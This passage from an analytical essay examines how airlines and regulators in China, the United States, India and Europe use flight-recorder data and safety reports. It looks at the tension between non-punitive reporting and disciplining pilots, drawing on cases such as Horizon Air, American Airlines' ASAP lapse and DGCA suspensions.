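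The 12-month condition is harder to defend. It sets a threshold of two events, which a pilot can reach through bad luck or by making more landings than her colleagues. It does let the airline see a pattern that an American gatekeeper may miss. A second event would be a good reason for a closer inquiry, but Shanghai Airlines also made it a reason to withdraw protection.

### More reports, but of what?

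Crews filed 4 reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. The 1,518 reports from 2005 to 2007 led to 77 notices to the fleet, 9 of which named the crew. Under the old policy, notices had routinely included names. Rosenkrans does not say how many of those nine notices followed a severe event and how many followed a late report or a repeated exceedance.

Growth in traffic can't plausibly explain a jump from 4 reports to 262 in a year. It might explain part of the later rise, but the article doesn't give the number of flights needed to check. The jump doesn't necessarily mean that crews had come to trust the airline. The recorder would reveal a hard landing anyway, and a pilot who hadn't reported it would lose the protection. A pilot unsure whether a landing had crossed the limit would therefore do best to report it. Many seem to have done so, because most reports concerned events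 that pilots only suspected or had misunderstood.

The subjects of the reports support the same conclusion. Hard landings made up 29 per cent, steep banks 25 per cent, fast descents 24 per cent, long landings 13 per cent and excess speed with the flaps out 1 per cent. That leaves 8 per cent, or about 120 reports in three years, for everything else, including suggestions. Trust would show most clearly in these remaining reports, where a pilot might mention fatigue or a confusing procedure that no recorder detects. Even so, 120 reports in three years is many more than 4 in one year.

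Fan also said that the exceedance rate did not rise as reports increased. If fear of punishment had been making pilots more careful, the rate should have risen once much of that fear was gone. Fan added that captains now felt comfortable letting first officers fly, and more landings by less experienced pilots would also tend to raise the rate.

He gave no figures for the rate, though, and the airline had adjusted its limits during the punitive years, which makes comparison with those years difficult. At best, the flat rate suggests that an airline can stop punishing small exceedances without getting more of them. The airline never removed the penalties for severe events, so the rate is not evidence about ending punishment altogether.

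The CAAC called Shanghai's programme a benchmark. Fang Jun, who coordinated the CAAC's international safety programmes, admitted that some other airlines still used flight data mainly to punish pilots. He said that its next guidance would restrict the use of the data to improving safety.

### Scoring discipline

The CAAC later promoted a different way of judging individuals. It set standards for pilots' working behaviour and discipline in 2018 and extended the campaign to all aviation safety staff in January 2020. It defended the results in *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), a paper China presented to an ICAO regional meeting.

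The paper reports that by the end of 2020 the north-east region had completed "quantitative behaviour and discipline assessments" of its flight crews, mechanics, air traffic controllers, dispatchers and airport security staff. In another region, 2021 guidance for assessing pilots covers flying, training, daily behaviour, management and instruction, and includes a list of misconduct. The paper contains no scoring table or account of what happened to people with poor scores. But it lists "No-punishment" among six typical problems that the CAAC planned to tackle in 2021, alongside "No-compliance" and "No-accountability".

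According to the CAAC, "human-factor events" in the north-east fell each month from September 2020 and reached zero in December. The fourth-quarter total was 59 per cent lower than in the third quarter and 55 per cent lower than a year earlier. The regulator concluded that the region now had "a positive and just safety culture".

The paper's figures do not show whether recorded events fell because the rate per flight fell, staff reported fewer events or there were fewer flights. The year-on-year comparison is between a quarter during the Covid-19 pandemic and one before it, and the paper does not give the number of flights for the region in any quarter. If flights had fallen by 20 per cent, a 55 per cent drop in events would be a drop of about 44 per cent per flight. If staff had also become half as likely to report an event, the true rate per flight would have risen slightly.

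The paper also omits the number of events, which may have been small given that one month had none. Totals of 22 in the third quarter, 9 in the fourth and 20 a year earlier would produce both percentages, and totals that small vary a lot by chance. The paper does not compare the results with those of a region that had not yet assessed its staff.

Recorder data could have partly settled whether reported events fell because staff were keeping quiet. If exceedances per flight had fallen about as much as reported events, silence would be an unlikely explanation, at least for the pilots, but if only the reports had fallen, it would be the first explanation to suspect. Shanghai's crews filed four reports in 2004, which would look like the airline's safest year by far if crew reports were the only measure.

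### Chinese rules since 2024

Chinese law now requires every airline with large aircraft to run a non-punitive flight data analysis programme, which the CAAC was only encouraging in 2003. The requirement is in the Ministry of Transport's operating rules for these airlines, *大型飞机公共航空运输承运人运行合格审定规则* (2024), which also require the programme to protect the data and their sources. The annex of definitions, *附件A 定义*, lists uses such as finding hazards, tracking trends and improving training, but does not list discipline.

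The rules also restrict how an airline may use quick access recordings outside accident and incident investigations. The permitted purposes include de-identified use, the analysis programme itself, maintenance and some court proceedings, all subject to ICAO's standards for protecting safety data. This restriction goes further than the American federal rule because it binds employers. However, the article that requires a non-punitive programme does not define punishment. Automatic suspension at 2.0 g seems hard to reconcile with that requirement, but an airline could argue that the suspension is a safety measure. The regulator may also inspect the raw recordings whenever it thinks this is necessary.

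Protection for people who report is more limited. The ministry's rules on safety information, *民用航空安全信息管理规定* (2016, amended 2022), describe the national voluntary reporting system as confidential and non-punitive. But that system excludes accidents, incidents and the lesser occurrences that companies must report, which are the events for which a pilot would most want protection. A person who fails to report an event that must be reported faces a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. The rules also include a sensible warning against using the volume of safety information as the only measure of an organisation's safety.

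Another regulation, *民用航空安全管理规定* (2025), has been in force since 1 July 2026. It lists ICAO's safety management standards among its legal bases and gives the companies the main responsibility for safety.

### Scores for individual pilots

Practice in Chinese airlines is harder to establish than the law. Wang, Wei and Zou (2024), in *Classification and management method of errors and violations*, write that the industry still focuses on holding people accountable after an event. They say most airlines judge a pilot's technique by whether the data crossed a limit. The regulator can also see far more flight data than it could in Fan's day, because a national centre has pooled data from different airlines since 2017.

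The three researchers want airlines to distinguish errors from deliberate violations, much as just culture does, but using a formula. They asked 76 instructors, captains and first officers to rate the likely cause of 68 kinds of recorded event on a scale from 1 (entirely lack of skill) through 3 ("hard to say") to 5 (entirely bad habits or attitude). They divide each event's average rating by 5 to get its violation weight, and class the event as a violation if the weight is 0.5 or more.

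This cut-off is in the wrong place. An event that every respondent rated 3 would have a weight of 0.6, so the method would class it as a violation even though no respondent had said it was one. High speed at low altitude has a weight of 0.57, from an average rating of 2.85. The method classes it as a violation even though the respondents leaned slightly towards a lack of skill.

Hard landings have a weight of 0.38 and count as errors. The captain who ignored two warnings would therefore appear to need more practice.

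For each kind of event, the method divides the pilot's count by the fleet's total and multiplies the result by the violation weight. The sum over all kinds of event is the pilot's violation score. The error score is calculated the same way, but with 1 minus the weight. The researchers illustrate this with two invented pilots, A with eight events and B with six. Applying their formulas to their own table of events gives different scores from the ones they published.

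| Pilot | Violation score, published | Error score, published | Violation score, recalculated | Error score, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.19 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 0.29 |

The published figures match a different calculation, in which each event counts towards only one of the scores and errors get a weight of 0.5 minus the violation weight. Correcting this does not change the ranking, but it reduces the ratio of B's violation score to his error score from about 157 to about 4.

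Most of B's violation score comes from one take-off without clearance, which counts heavily because nobody else in the fleet did the same. If one colleague had, B's points for that event would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.42 with no change in his own conduct. The method also ignores how much each pilot flies, because it divides by the fleet's events rather than the pilot's flights.

A more basic problem is that the ratings assume an inquiry that the formula does not require. The researchers asked respondents to imagine a pilot who had triggered the same event several times in a year, and to assume that an inquiry had ruled out aircraft faults and the environment and held the pilot responsible each time. The formula then applies their ratings to raw counts of events, whether or not anyone investigated them. The violation score therefore looks like a finding about conduct even when there has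 been no inquiry to justify one.

Wang, Wei and Zou recommend technical training for Pilot A and education about attitude and discipline for Pilot B, and they do not propose fines. They also recommend examining the safety culture of any fleet whose pilots have high violation scores. Li, Pan and Li (2025), in *Pilot Safety Performance Evaluation Based on Quick Access Recorder Data*, likewise offer their indicators to airlines for safety assessment and targeted training. A course in discipline is harder to keep neutral than one in landing technique, because colleagues who hear of it will assume the pilot broke the rules on purpose.

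## Three breakdowns: Horizon Air, American Airlines and India's regulator

Pilots' protection depends on employers and regulators keeping their promises about how they will use safety information. At Horizon Air, an American regional airline, the pilots' union accused managers of breaking such a promise. American Airlines and its pilots' union let a reporting programme lapse because they could not agree on what to promise. In India, the regulator suspended pilots for the kind of flying that flight recorders measure.

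Each dispute also tests a serious objection to protection, which is that it lets careless people escape the consequences until somebody dies.

### Horizon Air: access to the names

Horizon, a sister carrier of Alaska Airlines, had about 800 pilots in 2019. That July their union, a branch of the Teamsters, wrote to the board and chief executive of the parent company, Alaska Air Group. According to Gates, the union alleged that after a "safety-critical event" in the summer of 2018, managers "maliciously and improperly used protected (FOQA) information" against the crew. It did not describe the event but said that the entire monitoring team then resigned, including the company's own representatives. It also accused John Hornibrook, the vice president of flight operations, of overriding the gatekeepers' decisions, and other managers of identifying crews while discussing incidents in training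 classes.

The company denied all of this. Its spokeswoman, Bobbie Egan, said the programme followed FAA guidance and still had all its protections. She said of the 2018 event that "the company had no insight into who the crew was". She also said the company had never taken, and never would take, "punitive action against a pilot due to FOQA identified events".

No independent body appears to have checked either account. The resignations would be the union's best evidence, since the company's representatives had little reason to join a union dispute. But Gates cites only the union for the resignations and quotes no specific reply to that claim. If managers really did not know who the crew members were, they could hardly have disciplined them, but they could still have circulated enough detail for colleagues to guess. Identifying a crew in a training class would be punitive use as defined here,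 even if nobody lost pay, because it would damage the crew's reputation.

Hornibrook thought the greater danger was careless flying. On 27 November 2019 he wrote to managers and senior pilots: "If we sit back and do nothing, we will have an accident." In *Flight chief at Horizon Air alarmed at pilots' safety culture*, Gates lists the events of the previous two days that had alarmed Hornibrook. One aircraft had exceeded its maximum speed and another had flown too fast with its flaps out. Two crews had set off the warning that an aircraft is close to a stall. Another crew had found after take-off that their aircraft was 9,000 pounds lighter than they had been told. Hornibrook wrote that crews could have prevented most of the mistakes by following procedures, and he wanted them held accountable.

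A near-stall is a good reason for concern, but the list also includes two lightning strikes and a passenger who fell on the ramp. Hornibrook did not say how many flights there were or how many such events were usual. He called it the most difficult 48 hours of his time at Horizon, so a quieter period would probably have followed anyway.

An anonymous Horizon pilot disputed some of the blame. He said that pilots supply only part of the data for the weight calculation and cannot check the final figure. He also objected to a new speed rule. Horizon had set its limits 10 knots below each maximum, and he said that it now penalised any pilot who exceeded the lower figure, although a gust can add more than 10 knots. If he described the rule correctly, Horizon penalised pilots for the speed alone, whatever caused it. Gates does not report what the penalty was or how managers detected breaches. If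 managers relied on the recorder, the penalty would contradict Egan's denial, but they could also have observed breaches from the spare cockpit seat, where Hornibrook urged senior pilots to ride.

If the union's account is true, restricted access was the safeguard that failed. The federal rule does not stop an employer from misusing the data, so if a vice president overrides the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper has to rely on the union agreement or resign.

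The case gives little support to the claim that secrecy was protecting dangerous pilots. Hornibrook knew enough about these events to list them, and he wrote that pilots were making such mistakes "as a group". Names matter most when a few people cause most of the trouble. He could respond to a problem across the workforce by warning and retraining everybody. Gates also mentions a possible cause that disciplining individuals would not fix. That year, 90 of the longer-serving pilots had moved to Alaska Airlines, and a former Horizon pilot said the airline was hiring people it would once have turned down. Horizon's president replied that its pilots averaged about 3,000 flight hours, twice the legal minimum.

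Neither side appears to have announced how the dispute ended. The union met Horizon's chief executive on 4 October 2019 and expected a second meeting, but he changed jobs the next month and the union feared it was back "at square one". By July 2021, when the pilots ratified a wage agreement, Horizon had a different vice president of flight operations (Alaska Airlines, *Horizon Air pilots pass vote to amend labor contract*, 2021). In September 2022 the pilots approved a new contract with 99 per cent in favour (World Airline News, *Horizon Air's pilots ratify the new agreement*, 2022). Relations had evidently improved, but we can't tell from a vote on pay and benefits whether pilots trusted the gatekeeper system again.

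### American Airlines: an agreement that expired

The dispute at American Airlines was over voluntary reports rather than recordings. In 1994 the airline and its pilots' union, the Allied Pilots Association, started what became the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and other airlines copied it. Pilots report their own mistakes, and a committee of members from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report.

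*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes the programme's usual protections. The airline may not base discipline on a report, whether or not there is other evidence of the event. If the report is the only evidence, the FAA closes the case without action. If there is other evidence, the FAA sends a warning notice or letter of correction, and the airline may require retraining.

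A pilot could therefore report a mistake and still face discipline if the airline learned of it from another source. The auditors found that negotiations at American broke down because the two sides could not agree on how far to limit the airline's power to discipline pilots in such cases. An airline that monitors its flights automatically will have independent information about many events, so this limit determines how much protection a pilot gains by reporting.

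The union said that American was punishing captains for inadvertent lapses, and it wanted stronger protection. One of its officials, quoted by NBC DFW, rejected "any process that labels our pilots as reckless". The airline's spokesman said that it would have preferred to leave the terms alone. But according to Banstetter, in *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*, the airline had also offered to have teams review every event and to drop discipline for lapses that did not involve reckless behaviour.

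As written, that offer is close to the just-culture standard, but the union told its members that it would leave them "dangerously exposed". Both can be true if the pilots accepted that recklessness deserved punishment but did not trust managers to identify it. Dekker raises this problem when he asks who draws the line.

The two sides had other reasons for distrust. They had been negotiating a pay contract since 2006 without much progress. AeroSafety World (2008) reports that American's unions had accepted pay cuts after the September 2001 attacks and later learned of bonuses for executives. A group hostile to management had won control of the pilots' union the year before the lapse. "No one should ever allow safety to become a bargaining chip," said Bill Voss, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, in *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008).

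The agreement was due to expire in January 2008. The FAA extended it several times while the talks continued, then refused another extension, and the programme ended on 13 October. American offered pilots a confidential hotline and an online system run by its own safety department. The union told them to use neither and reminded them, "You have the right to remain silent," according to Air Transport Intelligence's *Voluntary safety reporting program suspended at American* (2008). Pilots could still report to a national system run by NASA. Neither the airline nor the union seems to have published how many reports the airline lost.

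American and the union announced a new agreement on 27 March 2009, about five and a half months after the lapse (Flight Safety Foundation, *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP*, 2009). The FAA still had to approve it, and in mid-May the auditors said American was still restoring the programme. In a memo quoted in FlightGlobal's *American reaches new ASAP agreement with pilots*, the union said the terms gave pilots the protections they needed and the airline its "programme fundamentals". The article does not explain how the two sides had settled the question of independent evidence.

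The agreement at American broke down because the pilots' protection had an expiry date, and both sides had to renew it during a fight about pay. Other airlines were vulnerable in the same way. Delta's pilots left their programme in December 2006, partly because the airline ordered extra flight tests for pilots who had filed reports, and did not return until January 2009. Pilots at US Airways and Comair also withdrew for a time. American and its pilots still negotiate the programme's terms. American Airlines and Allied Pilots Association's *2023 Tentative Agreement* (2023), a draft pilot contract, lists a revised letter on ASAP alongside letters on a ratification bonus and a new medical plan.

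### The death at El Paso

The auditors had a strong example of what ASAP's protection might excuse. On 16 January 2006, two pilots were running an engine at the gate in El Paso, Texas, when it killed a contract mechanic who was looking for an oil leak. Within 24 hours the pilots asked the committee at their airline, which the auditors do not name, to accept the accident into ASAP, and it did. An FAA inspector complained to the auditors that the pilots had operated the aircraft recklessly.

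The programme excludes "intentional disregard for safety", but the FAA had never defined the phrase. It gave only two examples, a first officer who falsely claimed to have inspected an aircraft before take-off and a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant. Before the FAA knew the cause of the accident, the committee decided that the pilots had not intentionally disregarded safety. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, later passed the inspector's confidential complaint to the airline and the union.

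Two years later, federal accident investigators named poor training of contract mechanics and the airport's failure to publicise a ban on high-power engine runs near the terminal as contributing factors. The FAA proposed a $55,000 penalty for the airline and sent the pilots warning letters about their "careless operation" of the aircraft.

These findings do not establish that the pilots were reckless, and just culture protects some ordinary carelessness. But the committee was wrong to clear the pilots before anybody had established what happened. It could have accepted the report provisionally and waited for the investigation. The Dallas hospital made the opposite mistake when it assumed gross negligence from a score.

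The auditors also argued that staff had come to see ASAP as an amnesty. Pilots at one airline objected when committee members asked for more information about a report. In the FAA's annual surveys, the share of respondents who thought that people saw the programme this way was 50 per cent in 2005, 16 per cent in 2006 and 25 per cent in 2007. The 2006 survey seems to have had only 12 participants, so 16 per cent probably means two people.

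The auditors wanted to exclude accidents from the programme because the authorities investigate those anyway. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid with a committee they trusted than with federal investigators. The auditors rejected this, arguing that professionals know they have a duty to be candid. Their own evidence weakens this argument, because pilots at four airlines had stopped filing reports when they disliked the consequences.

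### India: a regulator that suspends pilots

In late April 2016 India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), audited Air Pegasus, a Bengaluru airline with three turboprops. According to The Hindu, the audit found that pilots had repeatedly descended too fast close to the ground. One crew landing at Thiruvananthapuram had continued a bad approach instead of going around, and an official said they would have overrun the runway if it had not been nearly 11,000 feet long. The DGCA suspended five pilots for between a week and a few months. It also removed the airline's flight safety chief because he had not run the compulsory flight data monitoring properly.

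The Hindu does not state how the auditors learned of the fast descents. The recorders are the most likely source, because the airline had not reported the incidents and Indian rules required it to monitor every flight and keep the data for six months.

India did not keep routine flight data separate from the regulator's enforcement, and may never have done so. After an Air India Express airliner crashed at Mangalore in May 2010, an Air India spokesperson told The Times of India that when a hard landing exceeded the limits, the airline either took "suitable action" itself or informed the regulator, the DGCA, depending on the size of the excess. If a landing was hard enough, the airline could therefore report it directly to the authority that controlled the pilot's licence.

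A senior commander told the same newspaper that the captain in that crash had been "paranoid about hard landings" since managers called him in over one that was within the limits. The commander said that the captain, like many pilots at the airline, had begun to float above the runway to soften his touchdowns. This is one anonymous colleague's claim. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the court of inquiry blamed the captain for continuing an unstable approach despite three calls from his first officer to go around. The two accounts may both be true, since the airline had counselled him about how hard he landed and the inquiry faulted his decision not to go around.

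Air Pegasus is the strongest case for the objection. Pilots were flying dangerously, the airline was doing nothing about it, and only an outsider with access to the evidence could intervene. But the outsider could do so without punishing the pilots. Removing the safety chief dealt with the airline's neglect. The DGCA later suspended Air India's flight safety chief for a month after another audit, as Outlook Business reported in *DGCA Suspends Air India's Chief Of Flight Safety For A Month*. Suspending the Thiruvananthapuram crew could also be just, provided somebody had first asked them why they did not go around.

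Some Indian pilots said the DGCA punished pilots without asking them to explain. *62 Pilots Grounded in 6 Months for Violating Air Safety Norms* (50SkyShades, 2016), reprinted from the Hindustan Times, quotes one who complained that the regulator punished pilots for their descent speed "without asking the pilot for the reason". An official answered that the DGCA acted only on major violations and left minor ones to the airlines.

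The DGCA suspended 62 pilots in the first half of 2016, 30 per cent more than a year earlier. A ministry source attributed part of the rise to a 20 to 25 per cent increase in flying, which would leave a rise of only 4 to 8 per cent per flight. Unnamed sources said failed alcohol tests accounted for 45 per cent of suspensions and breaches of duty hours for 20 per cent, so exceedances can explain about a third at most. The DGCA refused to name the airlines involved. A senior official said that if it did, "they will start hiding violations", the same argument pilots make for keeping their own names confidential.

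Many later suspensions followed accidents and other serious events. The DGCA's chief told ThePrint that it had suspended more than 40 pilots over such events between January and August 2019, compared with 12 the year before. Two Alliance Air pilots temporarily lost their licences after landing about 900 metres too far along the runway at Jabalpur and running off it, according to Frontline. When an IndiGo airliner struck its tail on landing in June 2023, the regulator grounded both pilots during its investigation, then suspended the captain for three months and the co-pilot for one, as Outlook Business' *DGCA suspends flying licence of 2 IndiGo pilots for violating safety norms* (2023) reports. In these last two cases, the suspension rightly followed an inquiry, although being grounded during an inquiry may affect a pilot much as a suspension does.

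In February 2026, after several fatal crashes, the DGCA announced tougher measures for charter and other non-scheduled operators. Business Standard's *DGCA announces tighter rules for non-scheduled aircraft operators* describes random audits of cockpit voice recordings to catch unauthorised flights and falsified data. Pilots who break duty limits or try to land in conditions below the permitted minimum face suspensions of up to five years. The regulator also said that safety lapses "cannot simply be blamed on pilots" and that senior managers would be personally responsible. A falsified log is far better evidence about conduct than a descent rate, so it is a better target for enforcement. But auditors who listen for falsification will also hear everything else the crew said, and the announced measures set no rule for routine exceedances.

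India's pilots' organisations have recently been more concerned with fatigue. In a letter of 1 May, the Airline Pilots' Association of India complained that airlines accepted very few fatigue reports, which it called inconsistent with a just safety culture, according to Hindustan Times' *Pilots' body writes to DGCA over continued FDTL relaxations, cites safety risks* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Fatigue, rostering* (2026) reports that the Federation of Indian Pilots told the DGCA in September that pilots under-reported fatigue, partly because they feared for their careers. Both groups want stricter limits on pilots' working hours, but if they are right, a pilot facing suspension for a fast descent has a reason not to mention that he was exhausted.

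## European flight data monitoring: thresholds, personal scores and the limits of protection

European law forbids airlines to use flight data punitively, whereas the American rule binds only the regulator. Any airline in the European Union that flies aeroplanes above 27,000 kg must run a monitoring programme that is "non-punitive" and has "adequate safeguards" for the sources of the data. The programme is a condition of the airline's operating certificate, so demoting a captain merely because the recorder had logged 1.7 g would breach that condition.

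The protection has an exception. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes non-binding standards that show airlines how to comply. Under these standards, each airline signs a procedure with its pilots' representatives that sets out when it may withdraw confidentiality for "gross negligence or significant continuing safety concern". EOFDM's *Preparing a Memorandum of Understanding for an FDM Programme* (2015), a guide from a voluntary forum of European aircraft operators, explains how to write this procedure.

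Experts from EASA and ten national authorities went further in EAFDM's *Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015), accepting that in such cases an airline may base a decision to sanction a pilot partly on flight data, once the safety manager has assessed the case. Their guide is not official guidance from any of the authorities, but it suggests what inspectors would tolerate.

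Unlike gross negligence, a continuing safety concern can exist without any fault. A conscientious captain might still land hard after two rounds of retraining. The airline would have good reason to keep her from flying passengers until she improved, but no reason to fine her. Because the experts allow a "sanction" on either ground, an airline could punish her for a bad record and still claim to be following good practice.

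### Setting the limit

Suppose the captain's airline tells crews not to descend faster than 1,000 feet per minute in the last 500 feet before landing, and on one flight she descends at 1,350 (the figures for her descent are invented). The airline has to decide in advance which readings it will only count and which will lead to a phone call.

A trigger at exactly 1,000 would catch many crews who had flown well in bumpy air. ICAO's manual on flight data analysis, Doc 10000, therefore calls for a buffer that disregards minor deviations and spurious events (paragraph 2.4.5). The airline might, for example, set its lowest trigger at 1,200. The buffer should also leave crews room to fly by their normal procedures "instead of leading the flight crew to focus on" the monitored values. An anonymous pilot described a speed rule at Horizon Air that did the reverse.

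The drawback of a buffer is that the airline gets no alert when crews regularly descend at 1,150. To address this, EASA's standards also have airlines store selected measurements from every flight. Analysts can then see if the typical descent rate at an airport is gradually rising, without flagging anyone.

Airlines usually add further levels above the first trigger. EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024), a guide to combining flight data with other safety information, describes software that grades long landings by how far past the start of the runway the aircraft touches down. A landing is marked yellow beyond 750 metres, amber beyond 900 and red beyond 1,050.

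The red event was at Dubai, where the aircraft touched down at about 1,060 metres but still had 3,255 metres of dry runway ahead and a 10-knot headwind. The amber event was at New Delhi, where the aircraft touched down 27 metres earlier on a much shorter runway. It was close to its maximum landing weight, slightly fast, and had an 11-knot tailwind. With light automatic braking, the calculated margin was only 215 metres. The long touchdown used that up, so the crew had to brake manually. With 3 millimetres of water on the runway, even medium automatic braking would not have stopped the aircraft in time.

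EOFDM points out that most operators would look at the red event first. An airline that disciplined crews by event colour would punish the Dubai crew and overlook the more dangerous landing. The levels help sort a week's events, but somebody still has to look at the runway, wind and weight before deciding how serious each one was.

If the airline in the example sets amber at 1,300 feet per minute and red at 1,500, the captain's descent is amber. EOFDM suggests that pilots' representatives help choose the events and limits at the start and take part in any major change.

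### Removing false detections

Before anyone contacts the captain, an analyst has to establish that the event is real and relevant. EOFDM lists three sources of unwanted detections, each of which could produce a false alarm about a descent:

- A sensor fails or the data are corrupt. A faulty altimeter could show a plunge that never happened.
- The software is badly designed. If it calculates descent from the height above the ground directly below, an aircraft flying towards rising ground will seem to be sinking faster than it is.
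- The crew did something necessary and expected. At a ground speed of 140 knots, an ordinary 3-degree approach requires a descent of about 740 feet per minute, but a 5-degree approach requires about 1,240. The crew would set off the yellow trigger by flying the approach correctly.

Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, notes in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025) that airports near populated areas may use steeper approaches to reduce noise, and that the software can apply different limits at different airports. Setting separate limits for these airports stops the steeper approaches from triggering false alarms, so analysts don't have to keep deleting them.

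Some causes are harder to find. EOFDM describes an airline whose pilots complained that a new variant of a familiar aircraft "seemed to fall from the sky in the last few feet". Analysts compared it with older variants and found that it approached with its nose lower, responded erratically when pilots tried to raise the nose, and lost engine thrust faster. The airline informed the manufacturer and changed its training. Until then, a count of hard landings for each pilot could have made those who flew the new variant look worse than their colleagues.

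In a survey that EOFDM conducted in autumn 2023, 98 per cent of 46 operators combined flight data with occurrence reports, but only 17 per cent combined flight data with data on fatigue or air traffic. The sample is small and not necessarily representative, but it suggests that most analysts would have to ask a captain to learn that she was on her fifth early start, because their own systems would not show it.

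### Calling the crew

EOFDM wants airlines to write down in advance which events lead to a call, who makes it and how. Without a written rule, a manager could ignore one captain's reading and follow up another's. In the example, the rule might be that the gatekeeper calls about every amber or red descent that the analyst's checks do not rule out.

The European gatekeeper can be less independent than the American one. EASA's standards allow any third party whom both sides accept, but EOFDM notes that at some airlines only the safety manager can see all the data, and that at small ones the safety manager may also call the pilots. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, wants the role to be more separate from management. In its *Template Agreement for a Flight Data Analysis Programme (FDAP)* (2023), a model contract between an airline and its pilots' association, the association's representative calls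 the pilots and may not hold a management job that involves overseeing them.

The template makes the interview voluntary and forbids punishing a pilot who declines it. EOFDM asks only that the procedure explain what happens when a pilot is reluctant. IFALPA also wants the monitoring group to track how many calls the representative makes, because too many would reduce their value. This is another argument for a buffer, since crews will soon be less willing to talk if the gatekeeper calls them about every 1,050-foot descent.

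The call can also improve the captain's legal position. The European rule against prejudice covers her once there is an occurrence report, and a recording alone is not enough. According to European Commission guidance quoted by EOFDM, if she learns of a reportable event only through the monitoring programme, she has 72 hours from then to report it. Under the template, the airline treats such a report as if she had filed it on the day of the event.

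In the example, the captain might tell the gatekeeper that air traffic control had kept her too high until late in the approach, and that she had dived to reach the runway when she should have gone around. The safety department could then check whether other crews were diving towards the same runway. If so, the airline would raise the problem with air traffic control and remind all its crews to go around. The captain would get private advice. If she had ignored two warnings from her first officer, the airline would have to consider the gross-negligence exception.

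### Candour or usable evidence

According to EOFDM, stronger confidentiality makes crews more honest with whoever interviews them, but it also makes it harder for the airline to act on what they say. For example, the gatekeeper can tell managers that crews are diving towards a runway because controllers keep them high. If he cannot show them the recordings, the managers may not agree to spend money on the problem. A more open programme would give managers better evidence but probably less frank explanations. EOFDM thinks such a programme may still improve safety more, though it offers no data to support this.

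The forum proposes adjusting confidentiality to the airline's safety culture, with tight protection at first and wider use of the data as trust grows. This is reasonable, but managers who want the data have an interest in believing that their culture is mature. EOFDM suggests an independent assessment that examines how the airline protects safety information in practice and also asks staff for their opinions. Pilots' representatives should also have to agree, because wider use depends on pilots' trust.

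Some arrangements give managers more useful evidence without revealing more names. EOFDM describes software that assigns each pilot a permanent code number. Analysts can see, for example, that six fast descents belong to pilot 417 without knowing who that is, and the airline identifies the pilot only once the pattern clearly calls for a briefing or training. American programmes that destroy the link to the pilot after each inquiry cannot connect repeated events in this way.

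The airline can also limit who knows why a pilot is being trained. In one of EOFDM's examples, a trusted person in the training department sees the details, writes a training plan and passes it to an instructor without the flight data. In another, the safety department keeps its own record of any training prompted by confidential data, so nothing goes into the pilot's training file. An instructor can probably guess what happened if the plan includes many steep descents, but he has no flight data to show anyone.

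EOFDM would keep identifiable data from anyone who can impose sanctions or influence a pilot's career, such as the training and flight operations departments. The trusted person in the training department is a deliberate exception. The rule also limits the safety manager's role under the gross-negligence exception. He can assess whether the facts support a sanction, but if he also decides on the sanction, he may no longer see names.

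### Personal performance reports

Some airlines now send pilots regular reports on their own flying. One, which EOFDM calls Airline A, sends every captain a monthly report. It has 21 indicators for approaches, covering speed, rate of descent, altitude and configuration, and nine for the aircraft's structural and operating limits. Captains can compare their figures for the month with those for the previous month and the past year. Only the captain concerned and the programme's trustees can see the figures.

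The case for such reports is that they reveal habits that never cross a limit. In an example from EOFDM, a pilot raises the nose on take-off at an average of 1.8 degrees per second, slower than both the fleet average of 2.2 and the rate the training manual recommends. He sets off no alarm and fleet statistics look normal, so without a personal report he would probably never know. With one, he could correct the habit before anyone needed to call him.

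Airline A also gives each captain an overall rating, calculated as the number of flights minus the number of events, divided by the number of flights. One event in 50 flights gives a rating of 98 per cent. The formula adjusts for how much each captain flies, but a trivial event lowers the rating as much as a dangerous one.

The monthly rating is also unstable. Suppose a captain makes 50 flights a month and averages one event a month, with no change in how she flies. By chance alone, she would score 100 per cent in more than a third of months and 96 per cent or less in about a quarter. The report marks each indicator as up or down on the previous month, which could lead her to see progress or decline where there is none. The 12-month figure is a better guide.

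Reports like these may lead crews to "fly the recorder", as EOFDM puts it, and worry more about limits than about good airmanship. The captain who is too high near the runway could keep her descent rate below 1,200 feet per minute and land far down the runway instead. CASA gives a similar warning and advises operators to check whether a corrective action has just moved the risk elsewhere.

The incentive is stronger if managers use the figures to make decisions about people. EOFDM thinks the danger is greatest where pilots have no seniority system or negotiate their contracts individually, since a good score could then be worth money. It also warns that even comparing crews' fuel use may lead them to compete to carry less and less fuel. A high score is weak evidence of skill because it shows how closely a pilot follows procedures on ordinary days but little about how she would handle an emergency.

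The evidence on whether personal reports make flying safer is limited. EOFDM says that Airline A's reports, combined with training and other measures, "can be very effective" in highlighting risk, but it gives no exceedance rates from before and after their introduction. It also gives no measurements to support its warning about flying the recorder. IFALPA's *Pilot Self-Assessment Systems* (2023), a position paper on software that lets crews review their own flights, found "little evidence" that such tools improve safety. The FAA's survey and exceedance study of its own pilots does not answer the question, because those pilots received reports about the whole fleet.

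IFALPA has tried to restrict self-assessment tools without banning them. In the 2019 version of *Pilot Self-Assessment Systems*, it objected to rankings based on fuel use, and said that airlines should not advertise the software as a "safety enhancement" and that pilots should be able to delete their results. In an addendum to the template agreement, IFALPA (2025) accepts such tools only where an airline has an established agreement on flight data. That condition matters because only policy keeps a pilot's report private. Airline A's trustees can filter the same database by captain and severity, and would need to do little more to produce a league table.

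### What data-protection law adds

Pilots in Europe have a second set of rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to information about any identifiable person. Flight data usually qualify, since a date and flight number can identify the crew. They still qualify if the captain's name is replaced with a code such as 417, as long as somebody can link the code back to the name. The regulation exempts only data that nobody could reasonably trace to a person. EOFDM points out that matching an exceedance to a severe storm at a particular airport could reveal the date of the flight and then the crew.

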